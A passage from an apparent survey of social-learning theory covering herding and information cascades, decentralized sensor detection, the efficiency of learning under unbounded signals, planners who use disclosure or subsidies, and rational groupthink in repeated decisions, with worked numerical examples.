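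But that comparison changes the objective as well as who decides. The planner who succeeds cares only about the long run, while the people in Theorem 4 discount the future. A fair test would give the planner the same objective as those people. In the paper's formula, each person's payoff is the same discounted sum over the entire queue, multiplied by a positive constant that depends on her position. The sum includes people ahead of her, but she cannot affect their decisions. Everyone therefore ranks the outcomes she can influence in the same order, which makes them a team in Radner's sense.

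The common-interest principle then implies that the discounting planner's best plan is an equilibrium under the paper's definition. That definition requires each person's choice to maximise her expected payoff, given everyone else's rules, after every set of visible decisions that can occur and for almost every signal. If the plan violated this condition, one person could raise the planner's total by changing her own rule, so the plan wouldn't be the best.

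The best plan therefore satisfies the definition, and Theorem 4 applies to it. In the running example, a best plan exists because each position has only 256 possible rules when K is 2, and people far enough down the queue have almost no weight. A planner who dictates everyone's decisions but discounts the future also fails to achieve learning, so selfishness cannot be the reason learning fails.

Changing only how patient people are reverses the result. Suppose everyone cares only about the limit of the nth person's chance of being right. The block scheme is then an equilibrium, because it brings that limit to one and nobody can raise it. Impatience therefore explains Theorem 4. It is also why the discounting planner who sees the full history allows some wrong herds.

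People's objectives are aligned at any positive discount factor below one, although the paper describes a factor close to one as the case of fully aligned objectives. At zero, the objectives differ because each person cares only about her own decision. A higher discount factor gives more weight to people far down the queue. The alignment depends on the form of discounting, though. If each person gave her own decision extra weight beyond the common discount factor, her interests would conflict with those of the people ahead of her.

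These equilibria can go wrong for reasons other than impatience. In the running example, it is an equilibrium at every discount factor for everyone to copy the person immediately ahead. The whole queue then repeats Ann's decision and is wrong with probability 0.25. Bob can't gain by deviating, because his signal can at most cancel Ann's and everyone behind him would copy whatever he did.

When people are patient, the best equilibrium does much better than the one in which everyone copies Ann. The planner could use the block scheme, in which errors become rare far down the queue. As the discount factor approaches one, nearly all the weight falls on those distant people, so the discounted share of wrong decisions under the best plan approaches zero. The gap between the two equilibria is a coordination failure, which can occur even when people share the same aims.

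### Many sensors and one centre

Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar problem, but they can choose who reports to whom. Tsitsiklis (1988), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, analyses a network in which each sensor makes one observation and sends a short message to a fusion centre, which combines the messages to make the final decision. Under any reasonable rules, the centre's probability of error falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows.

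In the running example, a one-bit message can carry a sensor's whole signal, so the centre does as well as it would if the signals were public. Its evidence from 21 sensors is exactly as good as the evidence from 21 people in a queue who are ordered to reveal their signals. The sensors' messages indicate the wrong state just as often as those people's actions do, but only the wrong actions are counted as mistakes.

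When observations contain more information than the messages can carry, the designer has to choose which message each observation should trigger. With two possible states and binary messages, Tsitsiklis proves that giving every sensor the same threshold of evidence is optimal as the number of sensors grows. In a small network, different thresholds can be better even if the sensors are identical. A common threshold also makes the design problem manageable. Calculating the error with N different thresholds may require adding up 2^N patterns of messages, but with a common threshold only the number of messages of each kind matters, which leaves N + 1 cases. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) shows that a common rule that is optimal for infinitely many sensors is also approximately optimal for a large finite number.

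Messages can also pass through intermediate sensors on their way to the centre. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, prove that errors still fall exponentially if the number of steps from any sensor to the centre stays below a fixed limit. They call this limit crucial because the result does not seem to hold for a long chain of sensors, each passing a message to the next. A centre can receive more messages as the number of signals grows, but in a chain each later message has to carry everything that the early signals revealed. The queue with K = 2 has the same bottleneck, since the millionth person still sees only two decisions.

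## How slowly a queue learns when very strong signals are rare

Smith and Sørensen showed that selfish people who see the whole history all choose the right action from some point on if signals are unbounded. People can still make a great many mistakes before then. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found a simple condition on the signals that determines whether learning is efficient, meaning that the expected number of mistakes is finite.

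### How long a wrong run lasts

A person's private belief is the probability she would give to state H if she had only her own signal. F(x) is the chance that this belief is x or lower, averaged over the two states. For example, F(0.01) is the chance of getting a signal so strong that it leaves H at most 1 percent likely. With signals that treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient exactly when

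∫₀¹ 1/F(x) dx < ∞

Only values of x near zero affect whether the integral is finite, because that is where F gets small and 1/F gets large. If very strong signals are too rare, the integral is infinite.

To see where the integral comes from, suppose the state is L but everyone so far has chosen H. Let u be the probability that the public still assigns to L. The next person chooses L only if her private belief in H is below u. When u is small, this happens with probability about 2F(u), because nearly all such signals occur in state L. If she chooses H instead, u falls by about 2uF(u). Lowering u by a small amount du therefore takes about du/(2uF(u)) people.

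The chance that the run gets this far is proportional to u because, by Bayes' rule, the public odds on L measure how much less likely such a run is in state L than in state H. Multiplying the two cancels u and leaves du/(2F(u)). Integrating this over u gives the expected length of the run, up to a constant factor.

When learning is slow, the cause is long runs of people choosing the same action, because the queue rarely switches actions many times. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, prove that the probability of n or more switches between the two actions falls exponentially in n, whatever the signals. Each time someone chooses the right action, there is a reasonable chance that everyone after her will too.

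### The tail exponent

For many signal distributions, F(q) behaves like q^α when q is close to zero. A higher α means a thinner tail, so very strong signals are rarer. Learning is efficient exactly when α is below 1, because only then is the integral of 1/q^α near zero finite.

In a wrong run, the nth person breaks away with probability about 1/(αn), so the chance that the run outlasts n people falls like n^(−1/α). In the *Supplement to "On the Efficiency of Social Learning"* (2019), Rosenberg and Vieille show that the expected length of the opening wrong run, counted over the first n people, grows like log n when α is 1 and like n^(1 − 1/α) when α is above 1.

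The table shows how much the exponent matters by giving the average number of people who choose wrongly before anyone chooses correctly. Private beliefs follow a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to [q(1 − q)]^(α − 1).

| Tail exponent α | Among the first 1,000 people | Among the first million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
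| 1 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 290 |

Later wrong runs add to these figures. An infinite expected total can still grow so slowly that it matters little in practice. At α = 1, the expected total grows without limit, but the opening wrong run accounts for fewer than five expected mistakes in a queue of a million people. At α = 2, the loss is substantial.

### Uniform private beliefs

When α is 1, the beta distribution is uniform, and Rosenberg and Vieille can work out the opening run exactly. The probability that a private belief is at most q is q² in state H and q(2 − q) in state L. Ann is right with probability 0.75, as in the running example, but now she occasionally gets a signal that makes her almost certain of the state.

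After n − 1 choices of H, the public probability of H is 1 − 1/(2n), which gives 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8 for the first four people. The nth person therefore chooses L only if her private belief in H is below 1/(2n). If the crowd is wrong, she joins it with probability (1 − 1/(2n))². Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 1/(πn) that a wrong run lasts at least n people, or 1 in 315 for 100 people and 1 in 3,142 for 1,000. The expected length of a wrong run is infinite because the sum of 1/n grows without limit.

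If all signals were public, the standard upper bound on the chance of a mistake would be multiplied by π/4, or about 0.79, with each extra signal. An endless queue would then make fewer than two mistakes in total, on average.

When people are selfish, a single dissenter reverses the public belief, even after a long run of agreement. After 999 choices of H, the public gives H a probability of 0.9995. If the 1,000th person chooses L, that probability drops to one third. A new run then starts from almost even odds, with the crowd leaning towards L.

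Rosenberg and Vieille also found that the criterion stays the same if each person sees only her immediate predecessor's action. With uniform beliefs, the chance x(n) that the nth person is wrong then follows the rule

x(n + 1) = x(n) × [1 − x(n)]

The nth person's chance of making a mistake starts at 0.25 and eventually falls like 1/n. On average, the first 1,000 people make 5.4 mistakes in total, and the first million make 12.3.

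The pattern of mistakes is different when each person sees only the last action. She can't tell whether that action belongs to a long run, so a long run makes her less confident than it would if she saw the whole history. The opening run of wrong actions then has a finite expected length, but runs of right actions break more often, and the total number of mistakes is still infinite.

Learning is worse when each person sees one randomly chosen predecessor, and it is inefficient even if α is below 1. The person in position n + 1 has a 1/n chance of seeing Ann's action, which is wrong with a fixed probability, so the chance of seeing an old mistake falls too slowly for learning to be efficient.

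### Bell-curve signals

Economists often assume that signals are Gaussian, meaning that each is a measurement with bell-curve error. If the state changes the average measurement but not the spread, very strong signals are rarer than under any power q^α, so learning is inefficient.

Hann-Caruthers and colleagues calculate how slowly confidence grows in this case. Suppose that the measurement is centred on +1 in state H and −1 in state L, with standard deviation σ. Once the crowd has settled on the right action, the public log odds after t people are close to

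(2√2/σ) × √(log t)

With public signals, the log odds would grow in proportion to t. If σ is set so that a lone signal is right with probability 0.75, each signal adds 0.91 on average to the log odds of the true state. Solving the paper's growth equation for that σ shows that an unbroken run of 1,000 right choices gives as much information as about six signals, and a run of a million gives as much as between eight and nine. In the bounded example, the choices of a million people gave as much information as two signals.

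Gaussian signals also make the expected time until the last mistake infinite. The chance that the tth person is wrong can't fall much faster than 1/t, whereas with public signals it would fall exponentially.

Peter Sørensen conjectured in his 1996 thesis that the expected time is infinite for every signal distribution. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved this using signals whose tails are thicker than any power, which make long runs very unlikely. They also proved that when people see only actions, the public log odds always grow more slowly than linearly in t. With suitable signals, however, the growth can be as close to linear as one likes, for example t/log t.

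Learning isn't always slow when measurements follow a bell curve. Rosenberg and Vieille consider such measurements with the same average in both states but a larger spread in state L. An extreme reading is then strong evidence for L, and the integral of 1/F is finite exactly when the variance in L is more than twice the variance in H.

### Asking for a little more dissent

These results apply to people who act for themselves. A planner who sets everyone's rule can make learning efficient for every α, including those at which selfish people fail. According to Brandl and colleagues, Rosenberg and Vieille (2017) constructed such rules for uniform beliefs in the working-paper version of their article.

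Brandl and colleagues also use an explicit rule that works for any α. The rule puts a floor under the cutoff, which is how low a person's private belief in the crowd's choice must be before she goes against that choice. Among selfish people, the cutoff shrinks like t^(−1/α) during an unbroken run. The planner sets the floor proportional to t^(−1/β), with β between α and α + 1. People use their own cutoff while it is above the floor, and the floor after that.

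With uniform beliefs, the selfish cutoff is 1/(2t). If β is 1.5, the planner can use a floor of 1/(2t^(2/3)), which is ten times the selfish cutoff for the 1,000th person. The table compares what people do at different points in an unbroken run.

| Position | Breaks a wrong run: selfish | Breaks a wrong run: planner | Breaks a right run: selfish | Breaks a right run: planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
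| 10 | 9.8% | 20% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.0025% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.000025% | 0.0025% |

Extra dissent does little harm because very strong signals are much more often correct than misleading. With a small cutoff c, a person breaks a wrong run with probability about 2c and a right run with probability c². The planner's rule makes the 1,000th person 100 times as likely to break a right run, but she still does so only once in 40,000 cases.

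The reduction in mistakes is much larger. The probability that a wrong run outlasts 100 people is now about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 315 before. The opening wrong run adds 0.62 mistakes on average, however long the queue. Even if the crowd leaned firmly the right way from the start, some people would dissent by mistake, but an endless queue would contain only 0.90 of them on average, compared with 0.41 under selfish cutoffs.

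Mistaken dissenters also do less damage under the planner's rule. When people are more willing to dissent, following the crowd is stronger evidence that the crowd is right. By the 100th position, an unbroken run of H puts the public odds on H at about 110,000 to 1, and one dissenter still leaves them above 1,000 to 1. Among selfish people, the odds would be 199 to 1, and one dissenter would shift them to about 2 to 1 against H.

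The range for β follows from the same calculation. With a cutoff of t^(−1/β), the chance of breaking a right run shrinks like t^(−(α + 1)/β). These chances have a finite sum only if β is below α + 1. The chance of breaking a wrong run shrinks like t^(−α/β), which is slow enough to end wrong runs quickly if β is above α. Selfish behaviour corresponds to β = α, the lower edge of the range. Wrong runs then always end, but when α is 1 or more they take too long to end on average.

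Selfish people won't use the planner's cutoffs on their own. Suppose 999 selfish people have chosen H and the next person has a private belief in H of 0.003. Under the planner's rule, she would choose L. But the crowd's evidence outweighs hers, and H is right with probability 0.86. By choosing L, she would be taking the option that is probably wrong in order to benefit the people behind her.

For these signals, an infinite expected number of mistakes is a failure of incentives, because the same signals and two actions are enough for efficient learning once people follow better rules. Unlike with bounded signals, the planner can require ever stronger evidence before anyone dissents, so the risk from each dissenter shrinks toward zero.

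### People who underrate each other

People might also dissent more because they underestimate how often others receive very strong signals. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study people who make this mistake but interpret their own signals correctly. Everyone believes that the others' tail exponent is β when it is really α, and everyone knows that the others believe this.

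Someone who underrates others in this way learns less from each choice she sees, so her confidence in the crowd grows more slowly. Her cutoff shrinks like t^(−1/β) instead of t^(−1/α). When β differs from α, Arieli and colleagues prove that, for any α, learning is efficient exactly when β − α lies between 0 and 1.

If β is below α, people overrate each other and can herd on the wrong action permanently, even though signals are unbounded. If β is at least α + 1, people trust the crowd so little that even herds on the right action keep breaking up, and both actions continue forever. Between these extremes, a mistaken view of others helps the group but hurts the person who holds it.

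Brandl and colleagues point out that a planner can copy this behaviour by prescribing the same cutoffs, without anyone being mistaken. People who underrate each other still react differently from people who follow the explicit rule above, because they change sides after every dissent, as selfish people do.

Some evidence suggests that real people lean this way. Arieli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 experiments by Georg Weizsäcker, who found that people gave others' choices less weight than would have maximised their own payoffs. This doesn't establish that people underrate others by a helpful amount, or that they do so because they have a low opinion of others' signals.

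### Gaussian signals and the planner

The theorems about the planner assume a tail that behaves like a power of q, which excludes Gaussian signals with equal spread. A similar rule seems to work for these signals. For example, the planner could set the floor so that the tth person would break a wrong run with probability 3/t. Among selfish people this probability is lower, of order 1/(t√(log t)).

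The chance that the public is not yet firmly on the right side at position t then falls roughly like t^(−1.5), by the method Brandl and colleagues use for power tails, so these chances have a finite sum. Once the public is firmly on the right side, the chance of a mistaken dissent is smaller than 3/t by a factor that grows like e^(k√(log t)) for some constant k, so these chances also have a finite sum.

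If this argument is right, selfish people with Gaussian signals also fail because of incentives, even though Gaussian tails are thinner than any the published theorems cover. The criterion only distinguishes a finite total number of mistakes from an infinite one, so it doesn't establish how many mistakes the planner would avoid in a queue of realistic length. With such thin tails, even a finite total could be large.

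## Whether disclosure or subsidies can replace a dictating planner

A dictating planner can make people act against their own judgement. Brandl and colleagues ask whether a planner who cannot give orders could make learning efficient by controlling what people see and paying them to dissent. Rosenberg and Vieille had found that showing people only the last action, instead of the whole history, does not change which signals make learning efficient. Their result left open whether a better way of revealing past actions would.

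### Offers and payments

The planner sees every past action, but not the signals or the state. Before each person chooses, the planner sends her a message about the past, which could be the whole history, the last few actions or nothing. The planner may pick the message at random. Each person knows the planner's rule for choosing messages and interprets hers correctly, so the planner can keep her ignorant but cannot mislead her on average. For example, when messages leave people 90 percent sure of H, H is right 90 percent of the time.

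The planner can also offer a subsidy s for one of the two actions. Suppose the subsidy is for L and an agent, given all her information, believes H is the right action with probability p. Choosing H is worth p to her and choosing L is worth 1 − p + s, so she chooses L if p is below (1 + s)/2. With a subsidy of 0.5, she chooses L unless she is at least 75 percent sure of H. A subsidy of 1 would make her choose L whatever her signal, and her action would reveal nothing, so Brandl and colleagues consider only subsidies below 1.

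The planner's cost can be measured in two ways. The budget is the expected sum of all offers, accepted or not. The expenditure is the expected sum of the payments the planner makes. If the planner offers 0.9 to each of 100 people and one accepts, the offers total 90 and the payments total 0.9.

### Why a capped subsidy wears off

Theorem 1 covers the case where the signals' tail exponent α is at least 1, which makes very strong signals too rare for selfish people to learn efficiently. Under any disclosure policy and any subsidies, either learning remains inefficient or, with probability one, the subsidies offered come arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. Since 1 is the full value of being right, a planner who wants efficient learning must keep offering people almost everything they could lose by being wrong.

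Disclosure alone therefore never makes learning efficient for these signals. A finite budget doesn't either, because efficient learning requires infinitely many offers close to 1, which add up to an infinite total. A draft from February 2026 proved only that the budget must be infinite. The revised version also rules out a planner who can make offers forever but never offers more than 0.99.

An offer of 0.99 for choosing L makes a person act as if the public odds on H were 199 times lower than they are, but the effect fades because later people know about the subsidy. With uniform private beliefs (the case α = 1) and no subsidies, each choice of H in an unbroken run adds 2 to the public odds on H. If the planner starts offering 0.99 at the 1,000th person and the crowd is wrong, that person's chance of breaking the run rises from 0.1 percent to 17 percent. But someone who chooses H despite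 the offer must have had little evidence against it, so each choice of H now adds 398 to the odds. With the subsidy, the 2,000th person breaks a wrong run with probability 0.10 percent, compared with 0.05 percent without it. By the 100,000th person, both probabilities are about 0.001 percent.

### What information costs in mistakes

The proof of Theorem 1 compares how much the planner learns from a person's action with how likely that person is to be wrong.

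First, a private signal can reduce the chance of a mistake by only a constant factor. Suppose the message favours H but the state is L. Anyone whose own signal also favours H will choose H, and with uniform beliefs this happens a quarter of the time. So people will make few mistakes only if the messages are already accurate, and the messages cannot be more accurate than the planner's belief.

Second, the planner's belief changes little when people make few mistakes. The table gives the expected absolute change in the planner's log odds after one action, with uniform beliefs and no subsidy.

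| How sure the message leaves her | Her chance of a mistake | Expected movement in the planner's log odds | Movement per expected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (she sees nothing) | 0.25 | 1.10 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.022 | 2.2 |

Whatever the planner discloses, each expected mistake produces at most 4.4 units of movement. This limit holds even if the planner knows far more than the message reveals, because what the planner learns from an action depends on how the person responded to the message, and the message is accurate on average.

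Suppose the expected number of mistakes were finite. The expected total movement would then be finite too, so the planner's log odds could not grow without limit. But they would have to, because the expected number of mistakes can be finite only if the planner becomes certain of the state. Subsidies that stay a fixed distance below 1 change the figure of 4.4 but keep it finite, so the same contradiction arises.

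The argument fails when α is below 1, as it should, because selfish people then learn efficiently without help. With α = 0.5, someone whose message leaves her 99 percent sure provides about 16 units of movement per expected mistake, and this ratio keeps rising as messages become more accurate. The group can therefore reach certainty after a finite number of mistakes.

Brandl and colleagues prove Theorem 1 for tails that behave like a power of q. If the two tails have different exponents, the finite-budget result still holds as long as either exponent is at least 1. They conjecture that the theorem also holds for thinner tails, which would include the Gaussian signals with equal spread.

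### Paying for rare dissent

By Theorem 2, subsidies alone can make learning efficient if everyone sees the whole history. The planner can also make the expected total of subsidies actually paid as small as it likes.

The planner pays people to follow the same kind of cutoff rule that a dictating planner would impose. The planner needs to subsidize dissent only when the public belief is so extreme that people would set a cutoff below the planner's chosen level, and the subsidy is just large enough to raise their cutoff to that level.

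With uniform beliefs, the planner can use the same cutoff as in the dictated rule, c = 1/(2t^(2/3)) for the person in position t. If the crowd is right, the expected number of mistaken dissents is finite, as it is when the planner gives orders. If the crowd is wrong, the chances of dissent over the first t people add up to roughly 3t^(1/3), so the probability that the public does not yet firmly favor the right choice falls like e^(−kt^(1/3)) for some constant k, fast enough to keep the expected number of mistakes finite.

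The expenditure is finite too. The person in position t collects a subsidy with probability of at most 3c², or 3/(4t^(4/3)), and each payment is below 1, so the expected total over an endless queue is less than two. The budget is another matter. Here are the offers made to people at three points in an unbroken run:

| Position | Public odds that the crowd is right | Subsidy offered for dissent | Chance that she takes it |
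|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 110,000 to 1 | 0.9992 | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 0.9999999996 | 0.0025% |

The offers to the first 1,000 people in such a run add up to about 992. Hardly anyone accepts, because someone nearly certain that H is right still loses slightly by choosing L.

A planner who wants to spend less can use a lower cutoff. With c = 1/(20t^(2/3)), the planner offers nothing to the first 1,000 people, whatever they do, and expected later payments total less than 0.0023. Learning is still efficient, but the first 1,000 people make as many mistakes as they would without a planner.

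### What hiding the past can achieve

Disclosure can still be useful under Theorem 1. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, a person has a small probability ε of getting a signal that proves which state is true. Otherwise she gets a weak signal that is right two times in three.

If everyone sees the whole history, the second person copies the first unless she has proof to the contrary. A weak signal of her own can't quite cancel the first person's choice, because that choice might have rested on proof. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the queue starts out herding on the wrong choice with a probability of about 1/3.

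If the planner hides the first action from the second person, both follow their own signals. Both are wrong with probability 1/9, in which case later people follow them. They disagree with probability 4/9, and the third person's signal, which is wrong one time in three, then determines what later people do. The probability of a wrong herd is therefore about 1/9 + 4/27, or 7/27.

Either way, a wrong herd lasts until someone gets proof, which takes 1/ε people on average. If ε is 0.001, hiding the first action cuts the expected number of mistakes from about 333 to about 259. Both totals are finite, so Theorem 1 does not apply to this example. Brandl and colleagues note that a signal distribution with power tails can closely approximate the one in this example, with the same benefit from hiding the first action. If α is at least 1 for that distribution, the planner prevents some wrong herds,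 but the expected number of mistakes over an endless queue is infinite whether or not the first action is hidden.

The gains can be much larger than that. With α = 2 and a crowd of a million, the initial run of wrong choices alone accounts for about 290 expected mistakes when everyone sees the whole history. If the planner hides the history from the first 131 people and shows all of it to everyone else, the expected total is at most 45. The first 131 people make about 41 expected mistakes, and the rest can do at least as well as copying the majority of those 131.

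For an endless queue, the planner can hide the history from the person in position t with probability c/t. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) points out that rational people who see no history reveal their private signals, so in this version of the random-revealer scheme the planner doesn't have to order anyone to do so. If c is large enough, the expected number of mistakes among the first n people grows like log n. With α = 2 and full disclosure, it grows at least as fast as √n.

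The proof of Theorem 1 implies that no disclosure policy can make expected mistakes grow more slowly than logarithmically when α is at least 1. With uniform beliefs, the limit of 4.4 units per mistake means people make at least 1.7 expected mistakes among the first 1,000 and 3.3 among the first million, whatever the planner discloses. Learning is "inefficient" here because the total never stops growing, but these numbers are small, and a planner with a crowd of realistic size might be quite happy with them.

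Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *An Informational Rationale for Viewpoint Neutrality in Education*, find a similar reason to withhold information. In their model, students learn from teachers and outside sources, and later from one another's actions. A planner may want teachers to give less precise instruction, so that students' actions reflect more of what they learned elsewhere.

Hiding information can also backfire, as it does when each person sees only one randomly chosen predecessor. In *Social Learning through Coarse Signals of Others' Actions* (2025), Xu studies people who get only rough indications of what others did. Even with unbounded signals, they may never reach a consensus on which action to take. Xu rules this out with an extra condition, called double thresholds, on what people can tell about others' actions. A planner therefore has to be careful about which information to withhold.

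### Blurring private signals

A planner could also make people's own evidence less precise. In *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers study a regulator who can blur private signals but cannot add information. Everyone sees all past actions and knows how the regulator blurred each signal. The regulator aims to maximise the probability that the crowd herds on the right action.

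Blurring signals helps because a person with weaker evidence of her own will follow the crowd on less evidence from it, so the regulator can control how far the public belief moves at each step. The best plan uses many slightly informative signals to bring the public belief close to the point where a cascade would start, then lets one person have a much more informative one.

They find that the most this can achieve, when signals have accuracy 0.75, is a 0.9 probability that the herd is right. The last person whose action conveys anything must be willing to choose either action, depending on her signal, so the public odds before she acts are at most 3 to 1. Her action can multiply those odds by at most 3, so the herd's final odds of being right are at most 9 to 1. People who break ties by following their own signals reach 0.9 without any regulator.

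Results for other signals vary widely. If private beliefs are spread evenly between 1 − r and r, blurring cannot improve the outcome. If signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for H but only very weak evidence for L, then in some cases selfish people herd on the right action with probability barely above one half, and a regulator can raise that probability to nearly one. In every case, a regulator who fixes the whole schedule in advance does as well as one who watches the crowd and adjusts.

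With bounded signals, hiding the past works better than blurring in the long run. Someone who sees no history follows her own signal however confident the planner already is, so the 9 to 1 ceiling does not apply. Blurring leaves the crowd's history visible, and once that history outweighs every possible signal, the planner learns nothing more.

Arieli and colleagues leave open whether blurring could speed up learning when signals are unbounded. The argument behind Theorem 1 suggests that blurring could not make learning efficient when α is at least 1, because it cannot make very strong signals much more common.

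### An unlimited power to promise

The budget is infinite under a strict accounting that counts every offer, including those people have already turned down. When people act one at a time, each offer lapses before the next begins, so the planner never needs to hold more than 1 in reserve for the current offer, plus whatever is needed to replace past payments. On a platform where thousands of people choose at once, the reserve would have to cover thousands of open offers.

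A planner with a fixed reserve for the whole queue still could not guarantee efficient learning. By Theorem 1, the planner must keep making offers near 1, and with unbounded signals there is always some chance that a person accepts. Any fixed reserve therefore has a positive probability of running out, and once the offers stop, learning is no longer efficient. In practice this risk can be tiny. Under the cheaper of the two schedules above, the chance that total payments ever reach 0.5 is less than 1 in 200, which a government or a large firm could accept.

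Setting the offers precisely enough is harder. Under the first schedule, the 1,000th person in an unbroken run gets an offer that falls short of the value of being right by about 4 parts in 10 billion. If being right is worth 1 percent more to her than the planner thinks, the offer has almost no effect, and if it is worth 1 percent less, she takes the money whatever her signal. A gentler schedule would leave a wider margin, but Theorem 1 rules out any margin that stays above a fixed size. And if a small share of people care so little about being right that they take every offer, together they will make infinitely many mistakes.

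If the truth eventually comes out, the planner can avoid this problem by paying dissenters only when they turn out to be right. A person who values being right 1 percent more than expected then uses a cutoff about 1 percent lower, which does little harm. The expected cost stays finite, but the prizes become enormous. To produce the same cutoffs, the planner would have to promise the 100th person about 2,600 times the value of being right, and the 1,000th person over five billion times, which few people would believe. In the model, the planner never learns the truth, so the scheme would need a substitute, such as paying people when others imitate them.

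For a crowd of known size, it is probably sensible to hide earlier choices from some of the early people. This requires no money and no knowledge of how much anyone values being right, and it can prevent most of the mistakes. In theory, subsidies can keep the total number of mistakes finite even when the crowd is endless, but they depend on promised payments that get harder to set correctly as the crowd becomes more confident.

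Brandl and colleagues suggest studying a planner who pays people directly for revealing their signals. People could then inform others without having to choose actions they thought were wrong. This planner would also give people a way to share information that the dictating planner does not, and could in principle do better than any set of orders about what to choose.

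## Repeated decisions by people who act for themselves

Now suppose the same people decide repeatedly. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Groupthink*, give the example of theatre owners in different cities who each set a price for the same new musical. Every period, an owner sees the prices the others have charged so far and her own ticket sales, which are a private signal of how popular the show is. The owners don't compete for customers, so they care about one another's prices only as evidence of the show's popularity.

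In the general model, each person gets a fresh signal every period and then acts, having seen what her neighbours in the network chose in earlier periods. Nobody can stay wrong forever, because her own signals alone eventually reveal the state. That is true even when signals are bounded, so the question is how fast people learn. Formally, the learning rate, at which a person's chance of a mistake falls exponentially, is

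r = lim −(1/t) × log P(her action in period t is wrong)

as t grows. Factors that change more slowly than an exponential don't affect it.

### One person alone, and many who share

A person in autarky chooses wrongly after t periods if most of her signals have been wrong. Let p be the accuracy of a signal. The likeliest way for her to go wrong is to have barely more wrong signals than right ones. There are about 2^t/√t sequences in which half the signals are wrong, and each has probability (p(1 − p))^(t/2). Sequences with more wrong signals are rarer and only add a constant factor. Multiplying, the chance of a mistake shrinks like (2√(p(1 − p)))^t, so the autarky rate is

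r = −log(2√(p(1 − p)))

This rate is 0.144 when p is 0.75, so in the long run each extra period multiplies the chance of a mistake by 0.87. When p is 0.9, the rate is 0.51 and the chance is multiplied by 0.60 each period.

Harel and colleagues give the formula for other signals. If ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of one signal, the rate is the maximum of −log E[e^(−zℓ)] over all positive z, with the average taken in state H. For symmetric binary signals, the maximum is at z = 1/2, which gives the expression above.

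If n people can see one another's signals, each has nt signals after t periods. Each is then exactly as likely to be wrong as a person alone after nt periods, so the group learns n times as fast as a person alone.

The learning rate doesn't measure how much people learn in the first few periods. Suppose 101 people all see one another and each gets signals of accuracy 0.75. Their first actions reveal their first signals, and the majority of 101 such signals is wrong about once in 30 million. The group is therefore practically certain of the answer by the second period, whatever its learning rate. A low rate matters more when individual signals are weak or when each person sees only a few others.

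### How a wrong consensus lasts

Harel and colleagues study myopic people who all see one another's choices. If signals are Gaussian with the same spread in both states, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. This happens because a wrong consensus persists even after every member's own evidence has turned against it, which they call rational groupthink.

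In the running example, suppose the state is H, but all ten members of a group get an l signal in the first period and choose L. This happens only about once in a million times, but the learning rate depends on how quickly such events end, not on how often they begin.

Everyone now knows of ten l signals. Nobody will choose H until her own new signals include ten more h than l, which takes at least until period 11. Until then, everyone chooses L regardless of her signals, so nobody learns anything from the others. By period 11 the group has received 100 new signals, of which about 75 are h. Together they would easily outweigh the ten early l signals, but each person sees only her own ten new signals, of which perhaps seven or eight are h.

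In period 11, anyone whose new signals have all been h switches to H, if she breaks the tie by following her latest signal. In state H, each person has a 5.6 percent chance of such a run, so the chance that nobody switches is 56 percent. Such a run is nearly impossible in state L, so each person who sticks with L makes that state slightly more likely. If nobody switches, the nine others together add 0.52 to the log odds of L, about half as much as one signal would. A person then needs a lead of eleven h signals over l signals to switch, rather than ten.

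The evidence a person needs to switch keeps increasing for as long as the consensus lasts. Harel and colleagues show that it eventually increases by a steady amount each period. The more evidence people need to switch, the less others learn from their failure to switch, and the more slowly the required evidence increases. The steady amount is the one at which these effects balance. For ten people with signals of accuracy 0.75, it is 0.30 per period, with each of the nine others contributing 0.033.

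When a wrong consensus has survived for a long time, each person's evidence has most likely stayed just below this rising bar. In the example, this means each person's signals have been right about 63 percent of the time instead of the usual 75. Everyone's own evidence for H keeps growing, yet they all choose L, whereas a person deciding alone errs only when her own evidence is misleading. Harel and colleagues prove that if everyone has chosen the wrong action in every period so far, the probability that each person's own signals strongly favour the right action tends to one as time passes.

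### Why more people barely help

The same balance limits the learning rate. In state H, each person's chance of staying below the bar for t periods falls at a rate of 0.033. People's signals are independent given the state, so the chance that all ten stay below the bar falls at ten times that rate, or 0.33. Everyone is wrong while all ten are below it, so nobody can learn at a rate above 0.33, compared with 1.44 if signals were public.

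A larger group has more potential dissenters, but each needs stronger evidence to dissent. This threshold cannot rise faster over time than the evidence a person collects on average in state H. If it did, people would usually stay below it even in state H, and others would learn almost nothing from their failure to dissent. With binary signals, this average is (2p − 1) × log(p/(1 − p)), or 0.549 per period when p is 0.75. The average is also an upper limit on the learning rate for every group size. Four people who shared their signals would learn slightly faster, at 0.575.

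With Gaussian signals, Harel and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong consensus lasting from the start in a group of n people falls at 4(n − √n)²/(n − 1)² times the autarky rate. The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes. Its last column compares each person's own evidence for the right action, late in such a consensus, with the evidence she would normally have by then.

| People | Learning rate with public signals, as a multiple of autarky | Upper limit when people see only actions | Own evidence in a wrong consensus, as a share of normal |
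|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.37 | 17% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.78 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.31 | 52% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.76 | 94% |

A wrong consensus can therefore survive in a group of 1,000 even when each member has almost as much evidence against it as her signals would typically give her.

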